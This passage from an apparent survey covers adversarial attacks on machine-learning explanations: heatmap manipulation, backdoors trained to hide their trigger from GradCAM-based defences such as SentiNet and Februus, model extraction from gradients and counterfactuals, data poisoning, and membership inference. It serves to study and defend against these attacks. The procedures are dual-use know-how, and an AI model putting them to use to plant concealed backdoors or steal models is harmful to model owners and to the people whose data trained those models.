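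These attacks mostly just made the new heatmap different from the old one. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered one photograph, such as a dog, until its whole heatmap matched that of another, such as a cat. They attacked six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard image network, with 100 images for each. Rather than set a fixed budget for the change, they measured afterwards how close the altered images were to the originals and their heatmaps to the targets, using structural similarity, correlation and mean squared error. Both were close by all three measures. No predicted class changed, and the class probabilities typically moved by about a thousandth. Results were comparable on three other networks.

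### Why curvature matters

For a small change δ to the input, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues used this to argue that inputs with many features are especially vulnerable. In a model with a single unit, g(w·x), an attacker who changes each feature by ε can change the gradient by a relative amount proportional to ε‖w‖₁. If the weights have a fixed Euclidean length and are spread evenly over d features, ‖w‖₁ is proportional to √d. A typical ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the effect should be about seven times as large, and their attacks did work less well on CIFAR-10.

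In the single-unit model, though, all entries of the gradient grow or shrink by the same factor, so a heatmap that shows only relative importance doesn't change. Such a heatmap changes only when units with different weights gain or lose influence relative to each other, as the two inputs do in the max function.

Dombrowski and colleagues gave a geometric account of how an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same. It covers the function max(4x₁, 4x₂), which equals 4 along an L-shaped line with its corner at (1, 1). The gradient is perpendicular to that line, so it turns through a right angle between (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), a distance of only 0.02 along the line. An attacker likewise moves the input along a surface of constant output, looking for places where the surface bends sharply.

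Their theorem limits how far the gradient can turn. Let n be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let p and p₀ be two nearby inputs with the same output. Then

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀),

where λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the surface near p, d is the distance along the surface, and C depends on the weights. The theorem assumes that the network uses softplus, that its gradient near p never gets shorter than some positive length, and that the nearby part of the surface is in one piece. ReLU corresponds to an infinite β, so for a ReLU network the bound is empty.

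Softening the max function brings the gradients at the two points much closer together when β is small. With β = 100, the gradients are (3.93, 0.07) and (0.07, 3.93), nearly as far apart as before. With β = 1, they are (2.04, 1.96) and (1.96, 2.04).

The distance d is a weak point of the theorem because two images that look identical can be far apart along a strongly curved surface, and the bound then permits a large change. Noppel (2026) adds, in the Karlsruhe doctoral thesis *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, that the neighbourhood which satisfies the assumptions differs from input to input. There may be no single radius that works for all inputs.

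### Weaker results on tables of security data

An attacker who controls an input cannot always dictate its explanation. Mia and Pritom had much less success with phishing, malware, intrusion and fraudulent-shop data than the image attacks had. Two of their six attacks altered the record being explained. One used a genetic algorithm to try to reorder the SHAP values, but the rank correlation between the old and new attributions stayed between 0.92 and 1. The other, which targeted integrated gradients, failed on all 50 records it tried from each of three data sets and succeeded on 8% of those from the fourth, after running times of about two to 22 hours. Its inventors had reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on Android malware.

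Part of the gap may come from the implementation, since Mia and Pritom had no original code and rebuilt the attack from its description. They also ran the genetic search for only 20 rounds on neural networks. But tables also allow fewer valid changes than photographs, which have thousands of values that can all shift slightly without breaking any rule. After preprocessing, the shop data had twelve features, and the attack could change only the three numerical ones. Even then, it produced impossible values, such as domain names with a fractional number of letters.

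The four attacks that manipulated the model or the explainer's reference data mostly succeeded. An attacker with such access does not have to find a suitable change for each input.

### Backdoors that come with an explanation

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger, such as a small mark on the image. The victim might have downloaded the model or paid another company to train it. With an ordinary backdoor, the heatmap usually highlights the trigger because the trigger decides the prediction, and defenders exploit this weakness.

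Noppel trained backdoors that control the heatmap too. He fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on clean and marked images and minimised

(1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · distance between the explanation and a chosen explanation.

The backdoor was designed to keep the original model's explanations for clean images, so that the victim would notice nothing, and to produce whatever explanation the attacker wanted for marked images. The mark was a white square with a black border, 4 by 4 pixels including the border. Altering ten images individually to manipulate their explanations from GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a network's late layers, took about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Once the backdoor is in place, pasting the square onto an image takes almost no time.

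In the most deceptive version, the model classified at least 99.8% of marked images as "automobile", whatever their class, while the heatmap looked as if the mark were absent. Accuracy on clean images was 91% to 92%, about the same as before. The attack defeated two defences that rely on GradCAM. SentiNet cuts out the highlighted region and pastes it onto other images to see whether their class changes. That region overlapped the trigger by about 70% with an ordinary backdoor, but by 1% or less with Noppel's. Februus paints over the highlighted region before classifying the image. This cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6.3%, but Noppel's still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time.

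Unlike the input attacks by Mia and Pritom, the method also worked on tabular features. Noppel used ten rare web addresses as the trigger for an Android malware detector, because a malware author can add addresses to an app without breaking it. The detector then classified every malicious app with the trigger as harmless. Its ten most important features were almost always the ten the attacker had chosen, all typical of harmless software. On apps without the trigger, the detector's overall score barely changed, although it raised more false alarms.

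A service could run several explanation methods and compare the results. Backdoors aimed at one method often failed against another, but Noppel also trained a model that simultaneously fooled all three methods he tested.

### Which guarantee stops which attacker

Noppel classifies attacks by how they affect the prediction and the explanation, and ranks the possible guarantees by strictness. The strictest requires identical explanations. A looser one limits the change in the explanation to K times the distance between the inputs, and a still looser one allows any change up to a fixed size for inputs within a fixed radius. The gradient of the max function violates the K-times limit for every K, because two points on opposite sides of the boundary where the largest argument changes can be arbitrarily close while their gradients remain 5.66 apart. It satisfies the fixed-size limit if that limit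 is at least 5.66.

A guarantee may also cover all nearby inputs or only those with the same predicted class, and the choice depends on the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's goal | Prediction | Explanation | Guarantee that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distract the reader | stays | changes | similar explanations for nearby inputs of the same class |
| Change the answer and justify it | changes | changes | similar explanations for all nearby inputs |
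| Change the answer unnoticed | changes | stays | clearly different explanations whenever the class changes |

The last two guarantees conflict. If two almost identical loan applications get opposite decisions, one guarantee requires similar explanations and the other requires different ones. A lender therefore has to decide which attacker it is more worried about. All these guarantees cover only small changes to a given model's input, so they don't rule out a backdoor with a conspicuous trigger.

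### What the certificates prove

The simplest certificate uses the flat pieces of a ReLU network. If the explanation is the plain gradient, it stays exactly the same until the input reaches a crease between pieces, so the distance to the nearest crease is a certified radius. At (1.00, 0.99) that distance is 0.01/√2, or about 0.007. The gradient accurately describes the model inside this radius, but the radius can be tiny.

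A certificate can cover a larger radius if it guarantees only that most of the k most important features stay in the top k. Noppel describes one by Levine, Singla and Feizi for explanations averaged over many noisy copies of the input. Suppose that each copy gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If a feature's average score is p and the input moves by a Euclidean distance r, the average stays between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

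For r = σ/2, a feature with an average of 0.9 can fall only to 0.78, and one with an average of 0.2 can rise only to 0.37, so the first is certain to stay ahead of the second. A feature is certain to stay in the top k if these bounds allow at most k − 1 others to rank above it, and the number of such features is the guaranteed overlap. Because the service estimates the averages from samples, the guarantee holds only with high probability. The same averaging over noise can also certify predictions.

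This theorem requires only that the scores lie between 0 and 1. An explainer that always gives the corner pixels a 1 and the rest a 0 satisfies it perfectly, whatever the model does. The certificate is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what drives the model's output.

A lender that trains its own model can instead reduce the curvature during training. Between two inputs, the gradient changes by at most the length of the path connecting them times the largest norm of the Hessian along that path. For the softened max function, the Hessian's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most 8β. The two example points are 0.0141 apart, so with β = 1 the gradient can change by at most 0.113, and the actual change is also 0.113. With β = 100, the bound is 11.3 and the actual change is about 5.5.

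This argument requires a smooth model and the plain gradient, without absolute values. A ReLU network's Hessian is zero everywhere except at the creases, where all the change in the gradient occurs, so penalizing it would have no effect. Penalties on large weights also limit the curvature of smooth networks. With either penalty, training only encourages small values, and someone still has to compute the bound for the finished model. The explanation is still the true gradient of the model that makes the decision, so it remains faithful in that narrow sense. But the penalty changes the model and may make it less accurate.

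Ordinary adversarial training, which uses only attacks on the prediction, may be an easier way to get some of this protection. Noppel found in experiments that it was enough to make GradCAM heatmaps robust, but it doesn't provide a certificate of robustness.

Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the explanation without changing the model. The service predicts with the ReLU network and computes the gradient on a softplus copy with β around 1. On manipulated images, this restored the original heatmaps, and attackers who targeted the smoothed explanation directly came less close to their goal. An older method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image and gave similar protection, but it takes correspondingly more computation. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same result for a single ReLU unit if the noise has a particular bell-shaped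 distribution. For deeper networks, they observed only that the heatmaps look alike.

The curvature bound applies to the gradient of the smoothed function, which differs from the original function. At (1.00, 0.99), the softened max function with β = 1 outputs 4.67 instead of 4. Its gradient gives both features nearly equal weight, although a tiny change in x₂ has no effect on the original function's output.

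### Whether the explanation ought to change

One can object that both explanations in the max example are correct, because the gradient describes how the output responds to tiny changes, and that response differs at the two points. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that the saliency methods work correctly under their own attacks, and that the fragility lies in the network. Demanding stability for its own sake also becomes absurd when taken to the extreme. A lender that answers "your debt" to every refused applicant offers a perfectly stable explanation, and a penalty on the weights is smallest when they are all zero and the model ignores its input.

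The objection succeeds against stability as a measure of quality, but it is less convincing as a defence of the gradient, because few readers of a heatmap want to know about infinitely small changes. At (1.00, 0.99), increasing x₁ by 0.05 raises the output to 4.20, and increasing x₂ by the same amount raises it to 4.16. The smoothed explanation, which gives the two inputs roughly equal weights, is therefore the better guide to an increase of that size. The plain gradient is better for a decrease of 0.05, since lowering x₂ does nothing and lowering x₁ reduces the output by 0.04. If a service states the size of change its explanation refers to, users can test the explanation and judge whether a sudden switch reflects the model or the method.

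Explanations of backdoored models need the same kind of test. A heatmap that ignores the trigger may be a correct and very stable GradCAM output for the manipulated network, but a doctor or security analyst takes it to show which part of the input decided the class. Februus in effect tested that claim by replacing the highlighted regions, and the model still predicted "automobile".

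## Copying a model from its explanations

Several of the attacks described so far required the model's weights. An attacker without them can try to copy the model from the service's answers, which is called model extraction. Four scores were enough to copy the loan formula, and one explanation can be enough to copy the lender's decisions.

The refused applicant could have qualified with an income of 42 instead of 40, a debt of 14 instead of 15, or two and a half years in the job instead of two. If the lender lists all three changes and she guesses that the model is linear, she can work out the whole decision rule from this one refusal, without seeing a score. Each change adds the same missing amount to her score, so the weights on income, debt and years must be in the ratio 1/2 to −1/1 to 1/0.5, which is 0.5 to −1 to 2. In all three cases, 0.5 × income − debt + 2 × years comes to 10, so the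 lender must approve anyone who reaches 10.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), compared 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen of the studies concern model extraction, and the others concern attacks that infer who was in the training data or reconstruct private records. Across all 25, the researchers found five ways for an attacker to obtain an explanation.

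| Path | In the loan example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Released by the service | The applicant requests an explanation of her own result | Less revealing explanations, limits on queries |
| Derived by the attacker | She runs LIME herself on the lender's answers | Protection of the predictions too |
| Secondary disclosure | She finds or steals another applicant's report | Secure storage, access rules, early deletion |
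| Privileged access | An employee uses internal debugging data | Restricted access to the model and its training data |
| Released global artifact | The lender publishes a simple model that approximates the real one | Privacy tests before publication |

An attacker can still use the second method if the lender stops giving explanations. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample (2024)*, for example, describes an attack that changes whole patches of an image and estimates the gradient from the resulting predictions.

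Researchers usually call an attack "black-box" if the attacker doesn't know the model's weights. Oksuz and colleagues object that this term covers services that reveal very different amounts of information. A service that returns a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit per query, while one that returns the gradient for an image of 28 by 28 pixels reveals 784 numbers. They therefore describe what the attacker knows about the model separately from what the service returns.

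To measure what the explanation itself contributes, they define its marginal leakage as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

Here M measures the success of attacker A, o is the prediction, e is the explanation, K is the attacker's background knowledge and Q is the number of queries allowed. Everything except the explanation must stay the same. The difference can also be the number of queries saved. If the lender returns a gradient with each score, the attacker needs only one query instead of four to recover the loan formula.

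Many studies introduce a new attack method together with the explanation, so their results don't isolate Δ. Yan and colleagues made one of the cleaner comparisons in 2022, when they trained copies of image classifiers with and without explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that the explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and by 1.53 on small pictures of clothing. The gains were larger on the harder photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at 9.25 and 7.45 points.

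### Finding hidden units from gradient jumps

The theory of copying models from gradients began with *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018). For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one gradient reveals them all. If the service turns the score into a probability p with the logistic function, the attacker divides the gradient by p(1 − p) to get the weights.

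A two-layer ReLU network takes more work. Its output is

f(x) = w₁·ReLU(A₁·x) + … + w_h·ReLU(A_h·x),

where h is the number of hidden units, Aᵢ lists the weights from the d inputs to unit i, and wᵢ is that unit's weight in the output. A unit is active when Aᵢ·x is positive, and the gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the active units. When the input crosses a crease between two flat pieces, one unit switches on or off, and the gradient jumps by exactly wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ. In the function max(4x₁, 4x₂), the gradient changed from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The jump of (−4, 4) reveals the hidden unit that compares x₁ with x₂.

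To find the creases, the attacker draws a random line through the input space and requests the gradient at both ends and in the middle. If the gradients at the left end and the middle differ, there is a crease between them, and the search continues in that half. Otherwise it continues in the right half. Once the interval is tiny, the difference between the gradients at its ends gives one unit's weights. The attacker then moves along the line to the next crease. The attacker can't tell from these differences on which side of its crease each unit is active, so they request 2h more outputs and solve a set of linear equations to find out.

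In the proof, the line's length grows as h² and the final interval shrinks as 1/h³, so finding each crease takes about log₂ h⁵ = 5 log₂ h halvings. The h units together therefore need O(h log h) gradient queries, or at most a constant times h log h. The network has about dh weights, and each ordinary query returns only one number, so an attacker without gradients needs Ω(dh) queries, or at least a constant times dh.

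With h = 100 and d = 784, h log₂ h is about 660 and dh is 78,400. These figures leave out the constants, and the factor of five alone raises 660 to about 3,300. The theorem also requires exact gradients and hidden units whose weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out any network with more hidden units than inputs.

For ordinary networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. Copying a convolutional network for MNIST with 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for labels alone. Ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, so using gradients reduces the number of requests far more than the amount of data. The same kind of network on CIFAR-10 took 100 queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries by only about a factor of ten,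 and they helped very little in copying VGG11 with a ResNet-18.

### Copying without any images

*MEGEX (2021)* introduced a gradient-based attack for an attacker who, unlike the earlier ones, has no real images to send. A second network, the generator, produces artificial images on which the original model and the copy give different outputs, and the attacker trains the copy on the original's outputs. To train the generator, the attacker must know how the difference in outputs changes with each pixel, which depends on the original's gradient. Without explanations, the attacker has to estimate that gradient from many extra queries.

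Oksuz and colleagues report that MEGEX produced a copy with 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries. An earlier method without explanations needed 20 million for the same accuracy. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 91.61%. An encrypted service that takes 9.87 seconds per image, as Ke and colleagues' does, would still need more than nine months to answer 2.5 million queries one after another, even without computing a gradient.

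Services often process gradients before showing them, and this sometimes defeats the attack. A follow-up paper, also called *MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022), tested SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. On CIFAR-10, copies made with SmoothGrad reached only about 40% to 60% accuracy, and those made with integrated gradients about 40%. On pictures of clothing, the attack worked about as well with SmoothGrad as with the plain gradient, but failed again with integrated gradients. On photographs of house numbers, every version of the attack succeeded, but so did queries from an untrained generator, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

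SmoothGrad offered practically no protection in the experiments by Milli and colleagues. Their attacker had suitable images and used the gradients only to train the copied model, while MEGEX also uses them to create useful images. More smoothing did not help the defender either, since averaging over 25 noisy versions of an image gave the 60% result and averaging over 1 or 10 gave the 40% results.

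The failure with integrated gradients may be partly due to the attack. Miura and colleagues used a reference of all zeros, stretched the input by one part in 100 million and compared the explanations before and after. If the explanation averaged the gradient exactly along the whole line from the reference to the input, the difference would reveal the gradient at the new end of the line. But the explanation averaged the gradient at only 50 points, and the stretch moved them all outward by the same tiny proportion. Such a small shift almost never takes a point across a crease, so the difference mostly repeats the old average. Miura and colleagues attribute the failure to the tiny flat pieces of deep networks. A larger stretch might work better, at least on small networks.

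### Why counterfactuals are so useful to a copier

Most inputs are far from the decision boundary, so an attacker learns little from their labels about where it lies. A counterfactual is usually just across the boundary, so it shows the attacker roughly where the decision changes. Each query also yields one example of each class, so the copy isn't trained mostly on refusals.

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained copies on such pairs. One target was a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, trained on the Adult data, which are US census records from 1994. With 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of test records. This attacker knew only how often each feature value occurred, such as how many people were married, and not how the features were related.

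An attacker with real records from the same source reached 94% to 95%, and one who knew nothing about the data and sent random values reached about 84% to 86%. Receiving several counterfactuals per query improved the copy further. Knowing the original model's architecture did not clearly help.

For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on predictions alone, using 8,059 real records. It agreed with the original only 81% of the time. But this baseline may be too weak to show how much the explanations leak beyond what the predictions already reveal. Its accuracy was 76%, about the same as a model that predicted a low income for everybody, since about 76% of the people in the Adult data earn 50,000 dollars or less.

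### Exact copies of trees and forests

A copy trained on examples can be wrong on any input between them. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) showed that an attacker can recover a decision tree's predictions exactly if the service always returns the nearest counterfactual and lets the attacker restrict the search to a chosen region, such as "debt above 14". A service that lets applicants exclude changes they cannot make would come close to allowing such restrictions.

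Suppose the attack targets the tree that refuses a loan when the debt is above 14 and the income is below 60, and that debts range from 0 to 40 and incomes from 0 to 100.

1. The attacker starts in the middle, with a debt of 20 and an income of 50, and is refused. The nearest counterfactual has a debt of 14, so there is a split at 14.
2. Among debts up to 14, the service finds no counterfactual. Every applicant in that region is therefore approved.
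3. Among debts above 14, the middle is a debt of 27 and an income of 50. The nearest counterfactual has an income of 60, which reveals the second split.
4. Two more requests, one on each side of that split, find no further counterfactuals.

Five queries recover the tree and also prove that nothing is missing. A random forest also divides the inputs into boxes, so one large tree can reproduce its predictions, and the same attack applies. Khouna and colleagues confirmed this only on COMPAS, a set of criminal records with five features after processing. In that test, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, probably because many of its trees repeated each other.

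For single trees, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older exact method that requires the service to reveal which leaf each input reaches. But in the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the number of splits on each feature. Ten features with five splits each could require almost ten million queries. Khouna and colleagues proved that no other attack that repeatedly divides the input space has a better worst-case guarantee relative to an attacker who knows the tree and only has to verify it.

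This attack would misplace the split if the service returned an approximate counterfactual, such as a debt of 12, instead of the nearest one. But that doesn't make approximate counterfactuals safe. When Khouna and colleagues trained ordinary copies on counterfactuals, approximate ones produced better copies than the nearest ones, apparently because they were more varied.

### LIME and SHAP as guides

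An attacker can also use feature attributions to choose what to query next. *AUTOLYCUS (2023)*, an earlier paper by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, describes an attack that uses LIME or SHAP to find the most important features, changes them to explore the model's decision boundary, and trains a copy on the model's answers. For a logistic regression on breast cancer data, 100 queries were enough to train a very similar copy.

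The method did poorly on images because LIME and SHAP values for individual pixels carried too little information to guide the search. Changing one pixel rarely affects the class. Complex trees were also harder to copy and needed a larger and more varied set of starting records.

### Attacking the original through its copy

A competitor might copy a model to avoid paying for it. An attacker might copy it to make adversarial examples, because she can query her own copy as often as she likes, compute its gradients and discard failed attempts without the service noticing. She then sends only the finished input to the original. An adversarial example transfers if it also misleads a model other than the one the attacker used to make it.

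Every adversarial example transfers from an exact copy, since both models always give the same answer. With an approximate copy, the attacker needs a safety margin. If the copy's score is never more than 0.3 away from the lender's, any application that scores above 0.3 on the copy will get the loan. To reach that score, the applicant has to overstate her income by about 600 more than she would with an exact copy.

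High agreement alone doesn't provide such a margin. A copy can agree with the original on 93% of ordinary records and still be wrong close to the decision boundary, where attackers place their inputs. Aïvodji and colleagues describe extraction as a first step towards adversarial examples, but they measured agreement and accuracy, not how many adversarial examples transferred.

### Poisoned training data and XRand

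An attacker may also use explanations to corrupt a future version of the model. For example, security companies collect suspicious files from many sources and retrain their malware detectors on them. Explanations show which features the detector associates with harmless software. The attacker builds a trigger from these features and contributes files that train the next detector to associate the trigger with harmless software. Noppel's backdoors required control over training, but this attacker only needs to supply some of the data.

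*XRand (2022)* presents a defence that hides which features matter most. It builds on randomized response, an old survey technique for embarrassing questions. In its simplest form, a person gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. For ε = 1, the person answers truthfully 73% of the time, so no single reply is conclusive. The technique satisfies local differential privacy, which means that replies are randomized before release and ε limits how much each one can reveal.

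XRand applies this idea to the top features of an explanation averaged over many inputs. It first reorders these features at random, favouring changes that do little damage to the explanations. It then adjusts each explanation to fit the model as closely as possible while keeping the new order in the average. Oksuz and colleagues point out that the published tests of XRand cover only backdoor attacks, so they don't show that it protects against extraction. If the lender applied XRand but kept returning exact scores, four queries would still be enough to copy the loan formula.

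### How well the defences work

Limiting queries is the most obvious defence, and it works best against attacks that need the most queries. Suppose a service allows ten queries per account per day and an attacker has 100 accounts. She can collect the 1,000 counterfactuals for the Adult model in one day, but the 2.5 million gradients for MEGEX would take almost seven years.

Monitoring for unusual queries has similar limits. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* notes that a monitor called PRADA could easily detect an attacker who changes images pixel by pixel. But Aïvodji and colleagues send all their queries in one batch, and when the queries are ordinary records, they look like a normal customer's. They argue that monitoring would therefore fail against their attack, although they did not test this.

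Adding noise to explanations has been a poor defense against extraction. *AUTOLYCUS* reports that neither noisy explanations nor noisy training data stopped its attack. Oksuz and colleagues report that, in a test on image classifiers, small deliberate distortions of the explanations changed the copies' accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Attackers can also average out independent noise. If the error in each reply has a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average of 100 replies has a standard deviation of 0.1.

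Private counterfactuals have worked better. Oksuz and colleagues report that when Ezzeddine and colleagues generated counterfactuals under differential privacy, copies made with them were only slightly better than copies made without counterfactuals. The test covered one type of attack, in which the copy is trained on the original's predictions and counterfactuals. Privacy also makes the advice less precise, and so less useful to applicants. If the lender tells someone to reduce her debt to 14,500 when the limit is 14,000, she may pay off 500 and be refused again.

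Differentially private training protects the records of past borrowers, but an attacker can still copy the model. Watermarks, hidden patterns that survive copying, help an owner recognize a stolen model that someone offers to the public. They do not help against an attacker who keeps the copy on her own computer to prepare adversarial examples.

If a model is as simple as the loan formula, the lender has to choose between keeping it secret and giving applicants accurate advice, because anyone with three accurate counterfactuals can work out the whole rule.

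## Finding out from explanations who was in the training data

The attacks so far took something from the lender, but explanations can also expose the past borrowers whose records trained its model. In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts the best treatment for a disease, where learning that a patient's record was in the training data reveals that the patient has the disease.

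### How training leaves a trace

Training makes a model more confident about the records it learns from. A neural network with enough weights can do this by moving its decision boundary away from individual training records. A record from outside the training data is more likely to lie near the boundary, where small changes to the input change the output noticeably.

Suppose the lender uses such a network and applies the logistic function to its score to get a probability of repayment, p. The gradient of p is then the gradient of the score multiplied by p(1 − p). For two people, the score has the same gradient as in the loan formula, (0.5, −1, 2). One is a past borrower with a score of 5, so p is 0.993 and its gradient is about (0.003, −0.007, 0.013). The other is a stranger with a score of 1, so p is 0.731 and its gradient is about (0.098, −0.197, 0.393).

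An attacker can summarize each explanation φ by its variance,

Var(φ) = Σᵢ (φᵢ − φ̄)²,

where φ̄ is the average of the entries. It comes to 0.0002 for the past borrower and 0.17 for the stranger. With a threshold of 0.01, the attacker correctly calls the first a member and the second a non-member. A stranger who is simply an excellent risk would also fall below the threshold, so the method makes mistakes. And if the service reports p anyway, the variance adds nothing in this example, because p already separates the two people. The explanation matters more when the service returns only a decision and the reasons for it.

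### The first experiments

Shokri, Strobel and Zick introduced this attack in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019). They tested it with equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time. To find a threshold, the attacker trained shadow models, which imitate the target, on similar data and knew which points were in their training sets. Three shadow models were enough to come close to the best possible threshold.

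| Data | Classes | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack on gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 100 | 1.00 | 0.75 | worked |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 100 | 0.98 | 0.52 | worked |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.29 | failed |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.53 | failed |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 2 | 0.64 | 0.61 | failed |
| Adult (census incomes) | 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | failed |

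The gap between training and test accuracy measures overfitting, the extent to which a model has learned its training records instead of general patterns. On Adult and Hospital there was hardly any gap, and even an attacker who knew the model's exact error on each record did no better than guessing. On the datasets where the attack worked, longer training made it more accurate. But overfitting alone was not enough for the attack to succeed. CIFAR-100 had the widest gap, yet the variance of the gradient differed so much from one image to the next that a single threshold for all images was useless.

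The number of features also affects how well the attack works. Shokri and colleagues generated artificial data with between 1 and 10,000 features and trained networks on 10,000 records at a time. Below about 100 features, the size of the gradient had almost no correlation with membership, because the records lie close together and members are as likely as non-members to be near the boundary. A correlation appeared at around 1,000 features and weakened when there were too many features for the networks to learn even their training records. The attack therefore works well on the Texas hospital records, which have 6,170 yes-or-no entries each, but poorly on a loan form with three figures.

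Integrated gradients and other methods that work backwards through the network leaked about as much as the gradient or slightly less. SmoothGrad and LIME, which probe the model with altered copies of the input, leaked nothing that the attack could detect. The evidence on LIME was thin. Because LIME is slow, Shokri and colleagues tested it on models trained with only 1,000 records, where the attack on plain gradients also failed on the shopping data. They did not consider the resistance a virtue, because the altered copies are often unlike any real data, and a faithful explanation should reflect whether a model has memorized its training records.

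LIME explanations do leak information about membership. LIME's small linear model has a constant as well as coefficients, and together they show roughly how far a record lies from the decision boundary. The variance of the coefficients leaves out the constant. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME to estimate this distance and reports success rates of up to 0.95 with one query per record. The attacker must first know whether about 30 to 100 other records were in the training data, to learn which distances are typical of members. The distance to a counterfactual is a more direct signal, but whether a larger distance suggests membership can depend on the method that generates the counterfactuals, so this attack also needs calibration.

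*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Naretto and colleagues found membership inference worked better against decision trees, and against readable models built to imitate opaque ones, than against the opaque models themselves.

### Naming a few people with near certainty

Average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk to individuals. Suppose an attack recognizes 1% of the members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its accuracy is 50.25%, barely better than chance, but those members have lost their privacy. An attack that is right about 70% of members and 70% of non-members is far more accurate, but among 1,000 of each it would identify 700 members and 300 non-members as members, so anyone it identified could plausibly deny having been in the data.

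Researchers therefore fix the false-positive rate, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags as members, at a low value such as 0.1%. They then report the true-positive rate, the share of members that it correctly flags. Random guessing would give a true-positive rate of 0.1% too. If an attack reaches 3%, it flags about 30 of 1,000 members and one of 1,000 non-members, so about 97% of the people it flags were in the data. That share falls when non-members far outnumber members. With 1,000 members and 100,000 non-members, the same attack would flag about 30 members and 100 non-members.

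Variance attacks look weak by this standard. In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues trained an attack on the explanations and the model's errors for four image datasets. It found 0.1% to 0.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about the same as an older attack that used only the model's outputs.

They then used the explanation to guide further queries. Their attacker replaces the most important pixels with averages of their neighbours, a few at a time, and records how the model's confidence falls. She then repeats this starting with the least important pixels. Removing important pixels usually lowers the model's confidence more for a member than for a non-member, perhaps because its confidence on members rests partly on memorized details. A second model, trained on confidence curves from a shadow model, predicts who was a member.

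Oksuz and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100 the attack found 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, was 0.915 to 0.931, where guessing gives 0.5. But the attack still did substantially better than earlier attacks when Liu and colleagues altered segments of the images without using any explanation. The marginal leakage, the part due to the explanation itself, is therefore smaller than these figures suggest. The seven explanation methods they tested also gave nearly the same AUC, although their heatmaps differ considerably.

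Huang and colleagues accounted for the differences between images that had made the single threshold fail. Their attacker trains some shadow models with the target image and some without it, and records the size of the explanation in each case. Suppose the size averages 2 when the image was in the training data and 4 when it was not, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. If the real service returns an explanation of size 2.2, and sizes are normally distributed, that result is about 600 times more likely if the image was in the training data. The comparison would work just as well for an image with averages of 20 and 22.

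They tested this on image classifiers that started from a pretrained network. With explanations that multiply the gradient by the input, a plain variance threshold identified 0.12% of the CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Comparing each image's variance with that from its own shadow models raised this to 2.5%, and using the sum of the absolute attributions instead of the variance raised it to 9.3%. A similar attack based on the model's error, which requires the correct label, identified 5.4%. The strongest attack had an AUC of only 0.64. Liu and colleagues' attack had a much higher AUC but identified a smaller share of members, though on different data, so an overall score such as AUC can understate the risk to the most exposed people. The shadow-model attacks require the attacker to train models for every person she wants to check.

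### What the DeepLeak percentages measure

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, compared 15 explanation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs to see which leak least about who was in the training data. Their attacker uses only the explanation. The attacker computes explanations on one shadow model, then trains a second model to distinguish members' explanations from non-members'. They ran the attack with 20 random seeds and kept the best result, which suits a worst-case audit but overstates how well a typical attack would work.

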